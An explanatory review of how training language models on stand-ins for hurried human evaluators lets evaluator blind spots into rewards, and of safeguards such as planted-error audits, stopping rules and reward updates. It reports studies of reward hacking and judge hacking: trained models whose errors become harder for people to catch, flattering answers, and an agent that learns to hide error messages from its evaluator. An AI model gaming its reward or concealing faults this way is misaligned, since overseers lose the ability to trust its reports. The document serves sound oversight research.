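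The defence of truncation is weaker. Llama 2 could process about 4,000 tokens, more than eight times the length the researchers allowed. And if truncation removes the relevant part of a passage, a better evaluator would not help the model find the answer, so this is a different problem from having an evaluator who is in a hurry.

### What survives for the two-test rule

Unlike the reading reward models, the two-test rule copies a habit of the evaluators and runs the program, so the reward doesn't depend on how persuasive an argument is. A model that solves a problem correctly gets the full reward, even if it was given only part of the problem statement.

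The programming experiment still had faults. A 384-token limit cut off about 30% of the problem statements (35% by another of the review's counts). The same limit applied to the model's programs, although some reference solutions are longer. Chandna and colleagues suggest these limits could have changed how the model wrote its programs and made them harder for people to judge. They did not rerun this experiment, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect.

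A rough calculation supports their view. If the shortened problems accounted for 30% of the wrong programs and the whole increase in false positives, the false positive rate on those problems would have had to rise from about 30% to about 91%. Shortened problems are probably harder to solve, so they may account for more of the wrong programs. But even if they accounted for half, the rate would have had to reach about 66%. The calculation does not rule out an indirect effect, because training on incomplete problems could also have changed how the model wrote programs for complete ones.

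The model trained on true correctness is a better control. Wen and colleagues do not state whether that training run used the same limits. If it did, the shortened problems alone did not cause the large rise in false positives, though they might have added to it in combination with the two easy tests.

Gaps in the APPS tests matter less here because the false positive rate is based only on programs that failed the suite. A program that fails a valid test is wrong even if other tests are missing.

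Training on the two-test rule therefore probably made errors harder for these students to catch, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A rerun with complete problem statements and several trained models would help settle it. Judging one new model against the base model on 250 problems would take about 83 hours of evaluators' time, and each additional model would add about 42 hours.

### Other models trained against incomplete tests

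Zhang's experiment, described earlier, also rewarded programs for passing a few tests, and this hardly affected the models' results on new tasks. Before the main runs, Zhang set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss. The upper limit on the measured loss was 0.75 points.

The smaller test sets did reward wrong programs. On the 77 training tasks where a preliminary check had found gaps in the tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that failed the larger set. About 48% were definitely wrong (interval 36% to 61%), and many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger test set or its time limits. A builder who treats every failure on a larger test set as the kind of oversight a human evaluator would make could overestimate how common those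 oversights are.

Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same errors, and that doubling the training to 800 steps did not make these errors more common among rewarded programs. The small test sets seem to have let existing errors through without teaching the models new ones. On new tasks whose original tests had gaps, the models trained on few tests scored 1.6 points lower, a hint of damage. But five tasks produced 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in two other families of models.

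These results do not contradict Wen and colleagues' main finding. Zhang measured correctness with tests and never asked people to judge the programs, so the remaining errors could have become harder to spot without affecting the results. The studies do differ on how much a better reward helps. The full test suite improved correctness in Wen and colleagues' study, whereas the larger test sets made almost no difference in Zhang's. One reason may be that Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest tests for hard competition problems, while Zhang used the ordinary tests for simpler tasks. Zhang's models were also much smaller.

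Tests written by another model can work well too. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the tests used to train a 14-billion-parameter model, and the improvement was comparable to that from training with correct labels. However, those tests were meant to find errors, not to reproduce the tests a hurried person would choose.

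Other incomplete checks have done more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues (2026) on logic puzzles, in which the checker tested only a model's final classifications, not whether it had found the underlying rule. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while performance under a stricter checker stalled.

Less accurate checks have also given worse results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts. When a model trained on the weak judge's scores, those scores rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Training on a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time gave better results. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with at least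 92% improved it.

The students in Wen and colleagues' study judged 69% of the base model's programs correctly. A stand-in that reproduced all their verdicts would have the same accuracy, which is below the range in which either of these studies found good results. The tasks differ too much for 81% or 92% to serve as a general threshold, but the comparison shows the drawback of faithfully copying hurried evaluators.

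### Assertive, long and flattering answers

People's preferences also contain regular flaws unrelated to software tests. Wen and colleagues cite *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A biased reward model shows that a flaw can reach the training reward, but not that a model trained on that reward will acquire it.

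Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model using a reward model fitted to votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained language model produced longer answers of lower quality.

Sycophancy provides similar evidence. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on a public Anthropic preference dataset. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training models to score well on preferences sometimes made them agree with users at the expense of the truth. Unlike the students' missed bugs, this flaw can involve a real preference as well as an oversight, because someone may notice that an answer is flattering and still like it.

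The problem also appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. The withdrawal does not show which part of the training was responsible, so it is weaker evidence about stand-ins than a controlled comparison of rewards. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from users and from paid annotators. Users may reward an answer because it pleases them, whereas the students earned more when they judged a program correctly, and even they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

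## Keeping evaluators' blind spots out of training

A stand-in that copies people's oversights is right for rehearsing an experiment or studying evaluators, but a model that people will rely on should train on a stronger check if there is one. For programs, that check is the full test suite. Running 34 tests instead of two takes only more computer time, and training on the whole suite gave better results in Wen and colleagues' study. The builder should still keep a few tests out of the reward and use them to measure progress, since the model won't have trained on them.

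Often the only stronger check is an expert with plenty of time, who can't score every output in a training run. The builder must then train on a weaker reward that can, and use the expert's time to limit the damage from its blind spots. The table lists five safeguards, roughly in the order a builder would need them. Its hour figures assume ten minutes per verdict.

| Safeguard | When | Cost | Limit |
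|---|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Before training | About 60 hours of evaluators' time | Covers only errors the builder thinks of |
| Score fresh samples, with a stopping rule | During training | About 33 hours for 200 human verdicts | Detects harm only after it has begun |
| Combine cheap verdicts with careful ones | At each check | Roughly 65 to 200 careful reviews per estimate | Saves little once the cheap verdicts stop tracking the truth |
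| Update the reward | At intervals during training | Thousands of expert reviews | Passes on the expert's own blind spots |
| Discount approvals by what the evaluator saw | Whenever human verdicts feed the reward | Records of what evaluators checked, and a way to find what they missed | Theory and toy examples only |

A penalty for moving away from the base model can also slow the damage, but it leaves the blind spot in place.

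### Planting known errors before training

A builder can list a stand-in's blind spots by planting known errors in correct outputs and recording which ones it misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is a good example, testing language models that judge AI agents working in electronic health records. Two agents produced 1,260 runs on tasks such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a supplement if it was low. Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, then added some scripted runs, for a total of 193 correct runs. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs by copying correct ones and planting a single error at a known step in each copy.

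Six language models judged every run separately. Their score for each kind of error was the share of faulty runs they flagged minus the share of correct originals they flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of correct runs, but scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged. Judges that saw the whole run, including the replies from the record system, scored 0.75. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values.

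The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each kind of evaluator caught.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
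| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **All errors** | **416** | **91** | **71** | **87** |

The grader scored 91% overall but accepted every run with a skipped laboratory check. The checker and the majority of judges missed different errors, and together they caught 97%. Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less because their errors largely overlapped. All six combined scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. A builder who finds a blind spot should therefore add a different kind of check.

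The 97% is little evidence of how many correct runs the combination would reject in practice. Ghafouri chose correct runs that the checker had already passed, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when errors are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be about real errors. The study also used a single simulated record system and short tasks, with one error in each faulty run.

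The same design would work for the two-test rule. The builder takes correct programs and plants one fault in each copy, such as giving change for a 100 only as three 25s, or using a method too slow for long queues. Running the stand-in on these copies costs almost nothing. To learn what people miss, the builder could plant eight kinds of fault in 30 programs each, mix in 120 correct programs, and collect 360 human verdicts, which would take 60 hours. The correct programs are essential because the students in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have rejected about a third of the correct programs they saw. If students reject 60% of programs with a certain fault and 34% of correct ones, the fault accounts for only 26 of the 60 points. Thirty programs give a margin of error of up to 18 points, which is small enough to distinguish a fault that nearly everyone misses from one that nearly everyone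 catches.

### Scoring fresh samples during training

An audit before training can't cover errors the model hasn't learned yet, and the reward won't reveal them either. In an experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases the judge favoured, which looked the same as real improvement on the scoreboard.

Regular checks against known answers can expose a gap between judges' approval and actual accuracy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes small models trained on school mathematics, with language models as judges. Every 5 to 10 steps, the researchers measured accuracy on 200 problems kept out of training. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Checks can also show that a reward remains reliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward designed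 to express degrees of certainty stayed about twice as close to the truth as a comparison judge, even as the model's answers changed. The reward's average never exceeded the model's true accuracy.

For programs, a computer can run the held-back tests on 2,000 fresh outputs at every check, which measures correctness to within about two percentage points. Measuring evaluators' false positive rate requires human verdicts. If half the outputs are correct, 200 verdicts include 100 on wrong outputs, enough to detect a rise from 30% to 48%, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 13 points between two such samples. Ten checks of this size would take more than twice as long as Wen and colleagues' entire human study, so three (before, midway through and at the end of training) may be more realistic. Showing evaluators only wrong outputs would halve the number of verdicts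 needed, but they would soon learn to reject everything.

The builder should write down a stopping rule before training starts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert score 100 fresh outputs every 50 training steps, and they stopped training if the expert's score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the previous check. They found that the damage was hard to reverse and could begin at quite different points in different runs, so it is worth saving the model at every check and going back to the last good version if the score falls.

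Comparing each check with the best earlier result catches a slow decline, which might never trigger a rule that compares each check only with the previous one. When the outputs are programs, a builder might stop training if correctness falls more than three points below its best level, if the reward rises over three checks while correctness doesn't, or if the false positive rate is more than 13 points above the base model's. With many checks, one will probably cross a limit by chance, so the builder should confirm any alarm on a second sample.

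### An improvement that did not happen

Human approval can mislead as badly as the reward. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct both before and after training, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones each time. If their false positive rate rises from 30% to 48%, about as much as Wen and colleagues measured, they approve 69% of all outputs instead of 60%, even though the model is no more accurate.

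| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct outputs approved | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30% | 48% |
| All outputs approved | 60% | 69% |
| Correctness estimated with the old error rates | 50% | 65% |
| Correctness estimated with the current error rates | 50% | 50% |

Approval climbs by nine points although nothing has improved. An analyst who knows that evaluators make mistakes might try to correct for them. Approvals come partly from correct outputs and partly from wrong ones, so

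approval = correctness × a + (1 − correctness) × f

where a is the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve and f is their false positive rate. Solving for correctness gives

correctness = (approval − f) / (a − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges. With the error rates from before training, it gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 65%, so the correction increases the false gain from nine points to 15. With the current rates, it gives (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.90 − 0.48), or 50%, which is correct.

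In simulations for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the formula stayed unbiased when only the share of correct outputs changed, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same result. But a and f have to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this the "judge-invariance assumption" when someone reuses an automatic judge's error rates for a different model. Training on a stand-in is likely to violate this assumption. The method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses a calibrated estimate for a new model only if a test indicates that the calibration still holds. A builder can similarly measure a and f again on the trained model's outputs.

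### Dividing a budget between cheap and human verdicts

Measuring correctness again at every check requires careful verdicts, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate the number needed. In its two-stage design, an LLM judge rates every output and people rate a random sample. In the simplest case, the estimate is the average LLM rating across all outputs plus the average difference (human minus LLM) in the sample.

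Suppose a stand-in approves 1,400 of 2,000 programs, or 70%. Experts then review a random sample of 100 of the programs. The stand-in approved 72 of the 100, but the experts find only 50 of the 100 correct. The stand-in's approval rate in the sample is therefore 22 points too high, and subtracting 22 points from 70% gives an estimate that 48% of all the programs are correct.

Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust. It is right on average if either the predictions of human ratings from cheap ones or the assumed chances of reviewing each output are correct. Since the builder sets those chances, the estimate is still right on average even if the cheap judge is poor.

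A good cheap judge does reduce the number of reviews. Let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the cheap ratings predict, N the number of cheap ratings, and n* the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision on their own. Kim's variance formula then implies that people have to review

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

outputs. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 cheap ratings, 65 reviews are enough. With 400 cheap ratings, about 93 are. No number of cheap ratings can bring the requirement below 60, which is n* × (1 − R²).

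R² normally comes from a pilot study, and training can make it out of date. In the earlier invented example, the stand-in's correlation with correctness fell to 0.22, an R² of about 0.05. A builder who had planned 65 reviews assuming an R² of 0.70 would get the precision of about 68 human ratings instead of 200. The margin of error would grow from about 7 points to 12, although the estimate would still be right on average.

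Kim also considers how to divide reviews between groups of outputs. Suppose there are two groups of 500 outputs, with R² at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and n* is again 200. The plan with the fewest reviews needs 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A plan that concentrates on the first group, where the cheap judge is already good, needs 195 for the same precision. The savings are smaller when compared with reviewing both groups at the same rate, reaching 12.9% when R² differs greatly between the groups and barely exceeding 2% when it differs moderately.

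All of this treats the human ratings as the truth, so they should come from experts with enough time. If hurried students supply the ratings, the design will estimate how often students approve the outputs, including those whose flaws they miss.

When careful verdicts are very scarce, limiting the range of error rates considered for the automatic judge can make the estimated share of faulty outputs more precise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate that share together with the judge's error rates on faulty and on sound outputs. Their method chooses the values that make the observed verdicts most likely, but it confines each error rate to an interval calculated from the outputs that both the judge and a person have rated. For example, if the judge has approved 15 of 50 wrong programs, the method would keep its false positive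 rate between about 24% and 38%. The method uses 75% intervals instead of the usual 95% because wider ones would add little precision.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, these limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Setting separate limits based on how confident the judge was about each output increased the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

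But the true rate may lie outside the interval. For the simpler case where the analyst fixes each error rate at a single value, Shen and colleagues prove that a wrong value causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. In the false-improvement example, if the builder set the limits at 24% and 38% before training and the false positive rate then rose to 48%, the builder would estimate 60% correctness from 69% approval even when using the highest value allowed. The method assumes that all the outputs come from the same model, so the builder has to set new limits after each stage of training. The two-stage design is safer while a model is still changing because it doesn't rely on earlier error rates.

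### Updating the reward as training proceeds

A failed check also shows what is wrong with the reward. If the model has started writing programs that work only on small inputs, the builder can add a large input to the two easy tests. This makes the rule a less faithful copy of the evaluators, which is acceptable because the aim is no longer to copy them.

When there are no tests to add, the builder can retrain the reward. Ye and Benton train a model against a cheap language-model grader, collect expert feedback on the model's latest outputs, update the grader, and continue training. They tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short stories and with Claude Haiku 4.5 planning experiments for AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model played the expert and gave each output a written critique and a score.

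For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement the other methods achieved with fewer scores.

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
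| Updated by further training | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Changing the grader's instructions took little effort but soon stopped helping. For the experiment plans, it worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that six rounds of refining a judge's prompt against 54 expert-labelled code repositories also failed to fix the judge.

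Further training worked much better, provided the grader learned from the expert's written critiques. A grader trained only on the scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update. This suggests that builders should ask experts to explain their verdicts, even if that takes longer.

The savings are large only compared with having an expert score everything. The smallest version of the further training used 3,000 expert reviews at the start and 1,500 for each update. At ten minutes per review, that would be 500 hours of human work at the start and 250 hours for each update. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which might be more consistent than a human expert. The updated grader will also learn to overlook whatever its expert overlooks, whether that expert is a person or a model.

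### Discounting approval by what the evaluator saw

The records of evaluators' habits also show what an evaluator did not look at, so the builder can give less weight to an approval based on little checking.

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to base the reward for an approval on how the evaluator checked the program. Suppose half of all programs are correct and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones. Evaluators who run no tests also approve 60% of wrong programs, while those who try a boundary case approve 10%. A program approved without tests then has a 60% chance of being correct (0.45 / 0.75), and one approved after a boundary test has a 90% chance (0.45 / 0.50). The rewards for these approvals could be 0.6 and 0.9 instead of 1.

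This doesn't help with errors that nobody looks for. If no evaluator tries a long queue, a correct program and one that is too slow get the same discounted reward.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general problem. An evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each possible course of events s is. If G(s) is how much the evaluator would value s on seeing all of it, their feedback reflects the expected value

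Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

summed over every s. Ordinary RLHF treats this as the value of what really happened. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator trusts a log without errors, the agent learns to hide them. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, because the agent then produces long logs that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. A builder who discounts unseen work too heavily could encourage the same waste.

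If the builder knows B, they can search for values G that would explain all the feedback. This works when only one set of values fits, apart from a constant added to every value. If several fit, more feedback of the same kind can't show which is right. Lang and colleagues tested this on four toy cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for what the evaluator had seen produced it in three cases. In one of those three, several sets of values still fitted the feedback, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in G, as long as only one set of values fits.

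Real evaluators can't hold beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. Suppose an evaluator gives a piece of code a score of 2 because it is valid, without noticing that it has a hole. If they never notice a hole in anything they review, their feedback would fit even a reward that favours holes. But if they notice one in otherwise similar code and give it −3, the builder can infer that a hole is worth −5 and correct the first score from 2 to −3.

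For this to work, evaluators have to notice each important feature at least some of the time, and the builder has to know what they believed about each output. Lang and Forré show that a more general model of those beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent the evaluator's real values and feedback and still leaves only one answer. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is purely theoretical.

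The builder also has to know what the output contains, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Nobody can correct the score of 2 without knowing that the code has a hole. Habit records show that evaluators never tried a long queue, but the builder has to run a test with one to find out whether the program would have failed.

Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few labor-intensive evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. The builder can use records of evaluators' habits to decide where the full-information evaluations are most needed. For example, if evaluators rarely read the last quarter of a long answer, an expert with limited time should check that part first.
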